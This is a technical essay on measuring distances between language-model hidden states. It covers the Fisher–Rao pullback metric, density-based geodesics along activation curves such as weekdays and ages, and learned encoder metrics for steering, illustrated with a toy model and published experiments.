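The Fisher estimate is correctly far smaller for the move from (3, 0) to (6, 0) than for the move from (0, 0) to (3, 0). But it is unreliable for steps this long. It is more than twice the true KL for the move from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and about one twenty-fourth of the true KL for the move back. Entesari and colleagues note that neither the estimate nor the true KL bounds the other in general, though both are at most half the squared Euclidean length of the change in logits.

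To measure a long distance with a metric, one adds up the lengths of many small steps along a path and re-evaluates H at each. If the path can pass through any probability distribution, the shortest one from p to q has a known length, the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √(p(a) q(a))

This distance is 1.84 between the outputs at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and 0.095 between those at (3, 0) and (6, 0). The sum in its formula equals 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance, so both distances rank pairs of outputs in the same order. In a real model, a hidden state of a few thousand numbers can't produce every distribution over 100,000 tokens, so the shortest path through hidden states may be longer than this distance.

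Finding the shortest path takes a lot of computation. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues instead measure along the straight line between two states, which gives an upper bound on the distance. They tested this on autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. For 100 images from each of two datasets, a related quantity called path energy had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 between the straight and the shortest paths. The test used Euclidean distance between output images, so it is weak evidence about language models, where straight lines can cross sharp jumps between plateaus.

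### Earlier layers

Let s be a hidden state at an earlier layer, and let f be everything the network computes between it and the final state, so that h = f(s). A small step δ in s moves the final state by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of partial derivatives of each final coordinate with respect to each earlier one. Substituting Jδ into the formula for the final layer gives

KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

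G is the pullback of H to the earlier layer. *FishBack* notes that G is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix of the model's loss with respect to the hidden state, a standard approximation to curvature in optimisation.

The later layers can reverse which of two directions has the larger effect on the prediction. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model feeds the final one through a map that keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 20. Then J = diag(1, 20) and, at (0, 0), G = diag(8/3, 8). A step of 0.1 along the second axis has a predicted effect of 0.040 nats, three times the 0.0133 nats for the same step along the first. The exact KL for the second-axis step is 0.042 nats.

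The Fisher metric also passes the reparameterisation test that Euclidean distance fails. If we replace s with Ms and the next layer undoes the change, the Jacobian becomes JM⁻¹ and the step becomes Mδ. Their product is still Jδ, so the Fisher length of every step stays the same.

### How uneven the metric is in trained models

If G were a multiple of the identity matrix, Euclidean distance would rank small steps correctly. *FishBack* measured how far G is from such a multiple in GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 coordinates, using the exact matrix at 100 contexts per layer. It also estimated the leading part of G in two 8-billion-parameter models. The effective rank in the table is the exponential of the entropy of G's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. It equals the full dimension if all directions matter equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates.

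| Model and layer | Median effective rank | Share of dimension | Deviation from the nearest multiple of the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8, 16 and 24 | 4.3 to 5.6 | 0.10% to 0.14% | not measured |
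| Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 18 and 27 | 3.2 to 6.1 | 0.08% to 0.15% | not measured |

The deviations of more than 97% add little to the effective ranks. *FishBack* proves that the relative deviation from the nearest multiple of the identity is exactly

√(1 − PR/d), where PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ are the eigenvalues of G, d is the dimension, and PR is the participation rank, another count of how many directions matter. Any matrix whose PR is below about 6% of its dimension deviates by more than 97%. Even eigenvalues that fall off gently, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/768, would give a deviation of 97.9%. In the toy model the two directions differ 133-fold, but the deviation is only 70%, because in two dimensions it can't exceed 71%. The percentage therefore mostly reflects that G is concentrated in a small share of the available directions.

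As Picozzi points out, an invertible change of coordinates can also change the eigenvalues of G, though not its rank. At a single state where G has full rank, one could choose coordinates that turn it into the identity matrix. The GPT-2 figures are for the coordinates that training produced, which are the ones people use when they measure Euclidean distance. They don't show whether a single rescaling could remove most of the unevenness, which depends on how much G changes from one prompt to the next.

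The figures for the 8-billion-parameter models need more caution. *FishBack* kept only the 50 leading directions of G and computed the effective rank within them, which capped the result at 50, or 1.2% of the 4,096 dimensions. The omitted directions might matter. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, the largest retained eigenvalue is typically about 3,900 times the smallest. If the other 4,046 eigenvalues were only slightly below the smallest retained one, they would add up to about as much as the largest. The true effective rank could then be well above 50, though still only a few percent of the dimension.

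The choice of contexts may lower the figures further. *FishBack* took these spectra from its steering cases, which were selected so that the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the verbs under study and together had at least 70% of the probability. If three tokens had all of the probability, H would be the covariance of three points and its rank would be at most 2. Predictions are usually more spread out on ordinary text. In Picozzi's measurements of H across several model families, the 512 most likely tokens had 90% of the probability on average.

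Picozzi found less concentration. On natural text, the five leading directions of H accounted for 55% of the sum of its eigenvalues. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the 2nd to 80th eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their rank. Much of this pattern comes from the token probabilities. Picozzi multiplied each token's probability by the squared distance between its unembedding row and w̄, in standardised coordinates, and sorted the results. Without any fitting, this list predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues in nine further models to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

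The layers in between make G more uneven than H alone would. Each layer multiplies the metric of the layer above by its Jacobian on both sides, so moderate distortions can compound. *FishBack* shows that the unevenness can therefore grow towards earlier layers but doesn't have to. In all three models, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue rose overall towards the early layers.

### How accurately the metric predicts KL

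Picozzi made small changes to hidden states in 11 models from six families, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth, and compared the measured KL with the predicted value, ½ δᵀGδ. Picozzi computed G at the unchanged hidden state and fitted no scale factor. Across 99 cases, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The formula is a Taylor expansion, so the ratio must approach 1 as steps shrink, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. The test confirms that the calculation is correct and that a step can be large enough to measure yet small enough for the formula to hold. It gives little information about the larger changes people make in practice.

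Picozzi's experiment with a sparse autoencoder is more informative, because the autoencoder determined the size of each change. Picozzi removed one active latent at a time from layer 12 of Pythia-410M, 303 times in all, and measured the KL in the output. The Fisher estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL. The latent's activation, which for any one latent is proportional to the Euclidean length of the vector removed, had a correlation of 0.896. Activation alone therefore ranked the removals well, and the Fisher estimate ranked them almost perfectly, though the experiment covered only one layer of one small model.

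For larger steps, two effects distort the estimate. The softmax adds a term to KL that grows with the cube of the step if the logit changes are skewed, and the later layers bend the path that a straight step takes through the final activation space. Picozzi calculated both terms in Pythia-410M for four prompts and compared them with a direct numerical estimate of the cubic part of KL. The mean absolute error was 0.345 with the softmax term alone and 0.0176 with the curvature of the later layers included. We therefore can't tell from the metric at the final layer how quickly the estimate will fail at an earlier one.

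A poor estimate of KL can still identify a good direction. *FishBack* built small synthetic models in which it could exactly calculate the best direction for a given change. Its steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the longest step its theory guarantees to be safe for estimating KL, but the direction calculated from G still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the best one. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so the KL estimate may still have been accurate for these steps. Real transformers also have more complicated later layers than these models.

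### Computing with G

Running the remaining layers on the changed state gives the KL for a single known step directly, at any step size and without G. G is useful for comparing many directions, or for finding the step that achieves a chosen change with the least effect on everything else. Finding that step means solving Gx = q, where q is the gradient of the quantity to be changed.

Building the matrix is impractical for large models. In an 8-billion-parameter model, J alone would take 4,096 Jacobian evaluations per state. Entesari and colleagues give the cost of forming H as proportional to the vocabulary size times the square of the dimension, which is about 1.7 trillion multiplications for 100,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. Both *FishBack* and Picozzi instead compute the product of G with any given vector v in three steps:

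1. Compute Jv, the change in the final state when the earlier state moves along v. *FishBack* estimates this by running the later layers on two slightly shifted states and taking the difference.
2. Multiply the result by H. This means converting it to logit changes, subtracting their average under the current prediction, weighting each by its token's probability, and multiplying by the transposed unembedding. *FishBack* keeps only the 1,000 likeliest tokens, while one of Picozzi's two methods uses the whole vocabulary.
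3. Multiply by Jᵀ with one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training.

*FishBack* applies this procedure to random vectors to find the 50 leading directions, then solves the equations within those directions. This takes 140 products per case, or about as much computation as 280 runs through the later layers. The 450 cases on Llama-3-8B took 10.8 GPU-hours in total, about 86 seconds each. Picozzi uses conjugate gradients, which solves the equations by repeated multiplication. With the damping described below, it needs at most 85 rounds to reach a relative error of one in a million in the equations, however wide the model is.

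The solution can be sensitive to rounding. Picozzi compared the directions obtained with 32-bit numbers and with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models. In two Pythia models, the absolute cosine similarity between the 32-bit and bfloat16 directions was only 0.06 to 0.54.

That sensitivity arises because G has many eigenvalues close to zero. Solving the equations involves dividing by the eigenvalues, so tiny ones produce very large steps in directions that appear to barely change the prediction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds α to every eigenvalue by replacing G with G + αI, where I is the identity matrix. Picozzi typically sets α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue. In the toy model, that is 0.027, which reduces the ratio between the two squared lengths from 133 to 58. As α grows, the damped metric approaches a multiple of Euclidean distance.

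As with Mahalanobis distance, adding a damping term (a multiple α of the identity matrix) makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Picozzi tested this on 12 prompts by changing the coordinates of Pythia-410M's final states. When the damping term was transformed along with the coordinates, the solution stayed the same to within rounding error. When Picozzi instead added a fresh identity matrix in the new coordinates, the solution changed by a median of 123% of its own length. Picozzi therefore treats the damping term as a modelling choice. *FishBack* sets α to the median positive eigenvalue, so rescaling the state uniformly doesn't change the result, but rescaling it unevenly still can.

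### Is the metric canonical?

Picozzi calls the Fisher–Rao metric on outputs canonical, citing a theorem by the mathematician N. N. Chentsov. The theorem concerns metrics on spaces of probability distributions. For a small change u in the probabilities p, the squared Fisher–Rao length is

Σ u(a)² / p(a)

A small step δ in the final state changes the probability of token a by about p(a) (w(a) − w̄) · δ. Putting this into the sum gives δᵀHδ, so H is the pullback of the Fisher–Rao metric.

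Chentsov's condition requires lengths to stay the same when we split an outcome in a way that adds no information. Suppose a step raises the probability of token A from 1/3 by 0.03. A then contributes 0.03² ÷ 1/3 = 0.0027 to the squared length. If we replace A with two interchangeable tokens and choose between them by coin toss, each starts at 1/6 and rises by 0.015. Together they contribute 2 × 0.015² ÷ 1/6 = 0.0027, the same as before. The squared Euclidean distance between the probabilities doesn't meet the condition, because the split would reduce A's contribution from 0.0009 to 0.00045.

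By the theorem, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that passes for every such split. In outline, the proof uses the symmetry between outcomes to fix the form of the metric at uniform distributions. Splitting outcomes then extends it to all distributions with rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

This is a good reason to prefer Fisher–Rao to other metrics on next-token distributions. But the theorem doesn't determine which output to measure, and its condition is about statistical information, not meaning. Picozzi acknowledges that describing how probability moves between separate sets of tokens also requires a distance between the tokens.

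Yu and colleagues chose differently for image classifiers. They call Fisher information perhaps the most natural choice, but warn that neural collapse may make the resulting geometry troublesome. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to pack the states of each class tightly together. The predictions of such classifiers are often nearly certain, which makes H very small, as in the toy model at (3, 0). One of their alternatives pulls back the Euclidean distance between logits, which does not shrink as predictions become more certain. However, it gives a positive length even to a step that raises every logit equally. H is less often this small in language models, because their next-token predictions often remain uncertain, but it is at positions where one token is nearly certain.

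Even if we accept Fisher–Rao for the output, its pullback G is limited as a general distance between hidden states. G changes with the prompt and the state, so no single matrix works for all of them. G can also give some non-zero steps zero length, which a metric in the strict sense never does. This is partly an advantage for measuring behaviour, since a step with no effect on the output should have zero length. But zero length under G guarantees only that the second-order effect vanishes, so a long step in the same direction may still change the prediction, for example by crossing the edge of a plateau.

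### More prompts and more tokens

Averaging G over a set of prompts gives one matrix for all of them. A direction has zero length under the average only if it has zero length for every prompt in the set, so fewer directions seem to have no effect on the prediction. However, the averaged metric, like the causal distance, does not adapt to the state.

A more serious limitation is that the metric measures only the change in the model's prediction of the next token. Suppose a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in brackets. The next token is an opening bracket either way, so a direction that switches the answer from yes to no may have almost no length under the metric. But the attention blocks at later positions read the altered hidden state, and the answer changes one token later.

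Picozzi's work on reusable steering gives some evidence about these delayed effects. Picozzi averaged next-token metrics over four reference prompts, used the result to construct changes to a hidden state at the end of a prompt, and measured KL over whole continuations. Euclidean changes with matched effects on the training prompts caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much KL as these changes did. The next-token metric therefore captured something about later tokens too. But the continuations followed the same four prompts used to define the metric, so the test doesn't show how well the reduction in KL carries over to other text.

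Entesari and colleagues derive a version for whole answers. They add a vector u(t) to the final state at each position t and average H over the texts the unaltered model might have written up to that point. Multiplying this average by u(t) gives the gradient of the KL between whole answers, with an error that grows with the square of the added vectors' size. The bound on this error holds for a fixed answer length. One of its constants contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 316 for 100,000 tokens, so the bound guarantees accuracy only for very small vectors.

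Their method doesn't solve the bracket problem. It changes states just before the unembedding, after the last attention block, so later positions never read the altered states. The changes can affect later predictions only by altering which tokens the model writes. For a change at an earlier layer, the same decomposition of KL into next-token terms leads to

G(answer) = Σ E[J(t)ᵀ H(t) J(t)], where the sum runs over the positions t of the answer

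At position t, J(t) is the Jacobian from the altered state to the final state and H(t) is the Fisher metric. E is the average over answers sampled from the unaltered model. This matrix includes the effects that travel through attention. In the bracket example, the direction that switches the answer would get its length from the second token, provided the model is uncertain between yes and no. Estimating the matrix takes considerably more computation than the next-token version, because it requires sampling answers and sending each product through all their positions.

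## Distance along the states a model normally visits

Under any metric, as under the Fisher metric, the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps. Suppose a path π(t) runs from h at t = 0 to h′ at t = 1 with velocity π̇(t), and the metric assigns a matrix G to every state. The length of the path is

L = ∫ √[π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t)] dt, where t runs from 0 to 1

The distance from h to h′ is the length of the shortest path between them, which is called a geodesic. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, the geodesic is the straight line and the distance is Euclidean. If G varies from state to state, a curved path can be shorter than the straight line.

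### The density metric

Wurgaft and colleagues define a metric under which movement through rarely visited regions is expensive:

G(h) = I / (α p(h) + β)

Here p(h) is proportional to the density of the model's natural hidden states around h, and α and β are positive constants. A step of a given size counts as short where natural states are common and as much longer where none occur, because the denominator there falls to β.

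In the toy model, ordinary states evenly fill a band in which the first coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and the second from −0.05 to 0.05. Suppose we choose α and β so that lengths under the density metric are Euclidean inside the band and ten times the Euclidean length outside it. The step from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) stays in the band and has a length of 0.1. The step from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) leaves the band halfway, so its length is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Under the Fisher metric, the first step is longer, at 0.163 compared with 0.014. The order differs because the density metric measures how usual the states along a path are, while the Fisher metric measures how much the output changes.

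The toy model also shows how a shortest path can bend. The straight line from (−0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1) lies outside the band and has a density length of 18. A path that drops into the band, follows it and climbs out again has a density length of about 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.8. Under the Fisher metric the two routes have almost the same length, because the second coordinate hardly affects the prediction.

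Like Euclidean distance, the density metric depends on the coordinates, because it weights all directions equally at any one state. If we multiply the second coordinate by 100 and adjust the unembedding to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same, but the parts of the path that enter and leave the band now have a total length of about 100 under the metric. The straight line still has a length of 18, so it is now the shorter route.

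Using this metric directly requires estimating the density, which is hard in thousands of dimensions. In *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, Béthune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025) train an energy-based model, a network that gives low values to likely inputs, and derive the metric from it. On synthetic data spread around a circular arc, where the density is known, their metrics gave better shortest paths than the alternatives. Metrics based on the logarithm of the density produced paths with larger steps through dense regions than metrics based on its inverse. Wurgaft and colleagues use a simpler method with language models. They fit a curve through the natural states and treat it as the shortest path.

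### Fitting the weekday curves

Their main example is arithmetic with days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has four steps.

1. They gave the model 49 prompts such as "What day is four days after Monday?", covering seven days and seven increments. They recorded the hidden state at the last token at layer 28 of 32.
2. They reduced each state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave seven centroids.
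3. They fitted a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids. This curve is the activation manifold.
4. For the outputs, they kept the probabilities of the seven days and pooled the rest as "other". They averaged these distributions for each correct answer, took square roots, as in the Hellinger distance, and fitted a second closed spline.

They did the same for the months of the year, and fitted open curves for letters of the alphabet and for ages from 10 to 100. They measured the distance between two points along a curve by adding up the lengths of 150 short segments. The table shows how two activation distances correlate with distance along the output curve.

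| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Straight-line activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other.

### How much the correlations show

Distance along the output curve adds up the small differences between successive ages, so it measures how many answers lie between two outputs. It is about twice as great between the outputs for ages 20 and 80 as between those for 20 and 50. The Hellinger distance, which compares two outputs directly, never exceeds 1, and it is about the same for both pairs if the model is fairly sure of each answer. The low straight-line correlation for ages therefore doesn't show that straight-line distance is a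 poor guide to the direct difference between outputs.

Two ordered, evenly spaced curves would produce near-perfect correlations by themselves. Suppose the seven weekday centroids were all equally far apart, so the states held no information about which days are neighbours. A closed spline through them in calendar order, with evenly spaced parameter values, would have seven arcs of equal length. If the output centroids were also equally far apart, the distances between days along the two curves would have a correlation of exactly 1. Straight-line distances would be the same for every pair, so they couldn't correlate with anything. Any other order of the days would give the same result, as long as we used it for both curves.

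The real weekday states have calendar structure. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues took each centroid's position along the curve from its angle in the two main directions of variation, without using the calendar. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the shortest closed tour of the seven centroids recovers the calendar order in all the weekday curves fitted there. The straight-line correlation of 0.89 adds little to this evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the weekday figure from the centroids together with extra points interpolated along the curve, and those points would give a fairly high correlation even if the centroids were equidistant. On a perfect flat circle, straight-line distances between seven evenly spaced days would have a correlation of 0.99 with distances around the circle, so the extra 0.10 gained by following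 the weekday curve mostly reflects how much it bends out of a flat circle.

For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order. With 91 ages, the correlation is also insensitive to local spacing. If the steps between successive ages alternated between lengths 1 and 2 on the activation curve, and between 2 and 1 on the output curve, every short step on one curve would match a long step on the other. The correlation over all pairs of ages would still exceed 0.999, because sums over many steps even out.

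*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a condition under which path length in activation space is proportional to distance between concepts. For hidden states scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two states is 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. If the cosine similarity for nearby concept values is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between those values, with a negative slope at zero, then the squared distance between the states is about −2g′(0)d². Each small step along the curve of states is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between concepts, and the same factor applies to the length of the whole path.

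In GPT-2 Small, the hidden states for the years of the twentieth century followed the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Path length was nearly proportional to concept distance, with a correlation of 0.99, only when years were placed on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year the model was released. Distances on this logarithmic scale have a correlation of about 0.93 with distances in ordinary years. The correlation of 0.999 for ages therefore rules out a distortion this large, but the correlation of 0.89 for months does not.

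### Steering along the curve and back again

To test whether the curve has a causal role, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points on a path from one centroid to another and let the model finish its prediction. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

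They scored each path by its energy. To compute it, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p(a) q(a)), between the output p at each of the 50 points and the nearest distribution q on the output curve, then summed these distances. Lower energy means the outputs are closer to the curve.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line | Reverse test: R² of the optimised path | Reverse test: R² of the straight line |
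|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve rather than in a straight line lowered the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays, both paths have low energy. Spread over 50 points, their energies correspond to typical Hellinger distances from the output curve of about 0.08 for the curved path and 0.14 for the straight one. For ages, the distances are about 0.3 and 0.5, so even the curved path is often far from the output curve.

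The two steering methods differ in both the shape of the path and how much of the hidden state they replace. Straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state with a point between two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. Erasing the prompt's information may cause some of the damage along the straight line. When *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* confined both paths to the same 64 dimensions, the spline did no better than the straight line on weekdays.

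The reverse test starts from the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 distributions along it and searched for a path of hidden states that would make the model produce them. The search started from a straight line and could vary 32 of the PCA components. The R² values measure how closely the resulting path follows the activation curve, with 1 for a perfect match. In all four tasks the path moved from the straight line towards the activation curve. This is good evidence of a link, because the search used only the outputs as its target. The match is far from complete, especially for ages. The score also ignores movement in directions where the activation curve barely extends, so it could overstate the match.

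Wurgaft and colleagues infer that the density metric and the pullback of the output metric lead to approximately the same paths. The two metrics cannot be equal, because the density metric at any state gives the same length to equal steps in all directions. The pullback from eight output categories (seven days and "other") gives non-zero length in at most seven independent directions, apart from a small constant added to avoid zeros. The two metrics could still share shortest paths between particular states, but the reverse test did not compute shortest paths. It searched for any hidden states that reproduced the chosen outputs, and many different paths could do so because 32 components were free to vary and only seven independent probabilities had to match.

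### Between the weekdays

The spline passes through seven averages, one for each day, and interpolates between them. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs between days correspond to anything in the model. They moved the weekday token's state around the ring at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, much like the plateaus Janiak and colleagues found. In Llama 3.1 8B, the later state was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as it was at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When sensitivity was summed over all directions, the difference in Llama was only 12%.

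Steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave the same stepped response on the arithmetic prompts. Steering the answer position at layer 28, as in the original experiment, gave a smooth response. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a smooth curve there partly reflects how close the state already is to the output. A distance along the ring that tracks behaviour at layer 28 can fail to do so at layer 2.

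Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would place states on the arcs. They considered time of day, since late Monday might lie between Monday and Tuesday. But moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long step off the ring, along the direction separating late from early, changed it by one to two hours. They also considered uncertainty, but prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the state towards the centre of the ring instead of along the arc.

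In ordinary web text, states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the researchers substituted each of the seven days into the same text and subtracted the average of the seven states, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. Whether the arcs count as rarely visited thus depends on whether we hold the context fixed. If we do, a density metric estimated from real states would make the arcs long, and the spline would no longer be a short path through states the model often visits.

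These results weaken the case for a continuous weekday curve but don't settle the question. Changes in the weekday tokens' logits caused a substantial part of the step pattern, though seven peaks remained after the researchers excluded those tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural states, and that a concept with seven discrete values is especially likely to look discrete.

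### Continuous beliefs and grids learned from the prompt

Numbers are a better test of continuity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution's mean and spread. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states for different means lay on a curve. When the researchers steered the hidden state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predicted spread grew well beyond 100. Steering along the curve mostly preserved the spread.

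That clearly reduces off-target change, because the intervention was meant to alter only the mean. It is weaker evidence that the straight path passes through unnatural outputs, because the model's predictions also widened when Sarfati and colleagues switched the input itself from a mean of 300 to 700. The predictions took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The model therefore leaves the curve of constant spread even when the input moves it between the two beliefs, so which states are usual depends on which inputs we include in the reference set.

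Wurgaft and colleagues extended their method to two dimensions with a structure that Llama could learn only from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk of 2,048 words. Distance along a fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distance along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distance. On a 9 × 9 cylinder the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. The researchers supplied the grid coordinates, so the caution about supplied order applies here too. However, steering along one axis of the grid left the position on the other almost unchanged, which doesn't follow from the correlations.

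They also report 0.99 against 0.06 for a small video model that predicts the next frame of a scene with a moving car. However, the "output" here is a distribution over the car's positions that they computed from the distances between a hidden state and the points of the activation curve, not the model's own prediction. A close match between the two curves is therefore largely built in.

### From a few tokens to open-ended behaviour

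Weekdays, letters and ages are unusually convenient because each value of the concept is also an answer the model can give. Gupta and colleagues report that the seven weekday tokens have 74% of the next-token probability on the arithmetic prompts, but only 2% at the end of their ordinary sentences. With all other tokens pooled as "other", most of the prediction in such a sentence could change along a path without adding to the path's measured length. The choice of output categories therefore determines which changes count as behaviour.

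The method also needs labels to form the centroids, and researchers must decide whether the curve is open or closed. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts they have yet to test. None of these has an agreed list of values, and their effects extend over whole answers. Raj's steering experiments suggest that the order of the values can't be assumed either, since steering in either of two opposite directions raised the hallucination score. To fit a curve for sycophancy, researchers would first have to grade answers and choose prompts that differ in little else. They would then need to check real hidden states between the grades, because a spline joins the averages smoothly even if the model never produces states between them.

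## Metrics learned from data

The exact output pullback requires passes through the rest of the network at every state along a path. *FishBack* recomputed it at each steering step in GPT-2 Small, but kept the Jacobian fixed in its two 8-billion-parameter models to save computation. A fitted curve takes less computation, but researchers have to label the prompts and supply or infer the order of the labels. A learned metric can avoid both the repeated passes and the labelling. Researchers train a small model to reproduce a chosen distance between pairs of hidden states, then use it to measure steps. If the target distance compares the network's own outputs, the prompts don't need labels. Researchers still have to choose the target distance, how to represent the states and which states to train on.

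### From a matrix to an encoder

The simplest learned metric looks like Mahalanobis distance, with a fitted matrix M in place of the inverse covariance:

d_M(h, h′)² = (h − h′)ᵀ M (h − h′), with M = LᵀL

Writing M as LᵀL makes d_M the ordinary Euclidean distance between Lh and Lh′, so no squared distance is negative. Training adjusts L to reduce the squared difference between d_M and the target distance over many pairs of states.

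If we fit M to Hellinger distances between the toy model's outputs for pairs of states close to (0, 0), we get approximately diag(0.333, 0.0025), one eighth of the Fisher metric H at that point. The fit recovers the 133-fold difference between the axes without computing any derivatives.

A single matrix M can't measure longer distances accurately. The Hellinger distance is 0.63 between the outputs at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and 0.03 between those at (3, 0) and (6, 0). Both moves have the same difference vector, so every M gives them the same length. The least-squares fit gives both a length of 0.33, which is about half the correct value for the first move and ten times the correct value for the second.

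An encoder φ, a neural network that maps each hidden state to a shorter vector, doesn't have this limitation. Its Jacobian J changes from state to state, and so does its pullback metric:

G_φ(h) = J(h)ᵀ J(h)

The toy model has a perfect encoder, φ(h) = √p(h) / √2, where p(h) is the output distribution. The Euclidean distance between two of these vectors is the Hellinger distance, and the pullback is H/8 at every state. An encoder trained on Hellinger distances is therefore a small model that approximates the network's remaining layers.

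The encoder imitates those layers incompletely, because their output also depends on the other positions in the prompt. The exact metric at a given hidden state changes with the prompt, but the encoder takes only the state as input, so its metric there is the same for every prompt. Training also constrains only the distances between training states. If these states never differ along some direction, the training data don't determine how the encoder's output changes along it.

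This gap matters for steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces a state that no real input produces. An encoder trained only on natural states therefore has to extrapolate to the steered state, even if that state is close to a natural one.

### An encoder trained on output distances

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues trained such an encoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the weekday, month, letter and age tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues. The procedure has five steps.

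1. They recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 28 for 1,029 weekday prompts and 1,100 prompts for each other task. The weekday prompts consist of 49 questions in 21 wordings each.
2. They computed the Hellinger distance between the outputs for pairs of prompts, using the same output categories as the original experiments.
3. They trained an encoder to map all 4,096 numbers of a state to a vector with one coordinate per possible answer, so that distances between these vectors matched the Hellinger distances d. The main term of the loss was (‖φ(h) − φ(h′)‖ − d)² e^(−0.1d). Other terms rewarded reconstructing the state and matching the square roots of the output probabilities.
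4. For each pair of answers, they drew a straight line between the two average states and moved the points along it to shorten the path under the encoder's metric, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.
5. They inserted the points of the path into 16 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the outputs.

The exponential factor in the loss gives nearby pairs only slightly more weight, because it stays between 0.90 and 1 for Hellinger distances.

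The baselines were a straight line and the labelled spline from the original experiments. Lower energy again means outputs stay closer to the natural curve.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, labelled spline | Energy, learned metric | Final probability of target, both baselines | Final probability of target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
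| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned path had about a twelfth of the better baseline's energy on weekdays and less than half on months, but 1.5 times as much on letters and 2.8 times as much on ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute these losses partly to the baselines' failure to steer, since an output that hardly moves can stay close to the natural curve. This explanation fits ages, where the learned method gave the target far more probability, but is less convincing for letters, where the final probabilities were close, at 7.4% and 6.0%.

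### Did the metric make the difference?

The straight line and the spline replaced only the leading 64 principal components of the hidden state and kept the rest of the prompt's own state, while the learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference and list a straight line and a spline in the full space as future experiments.

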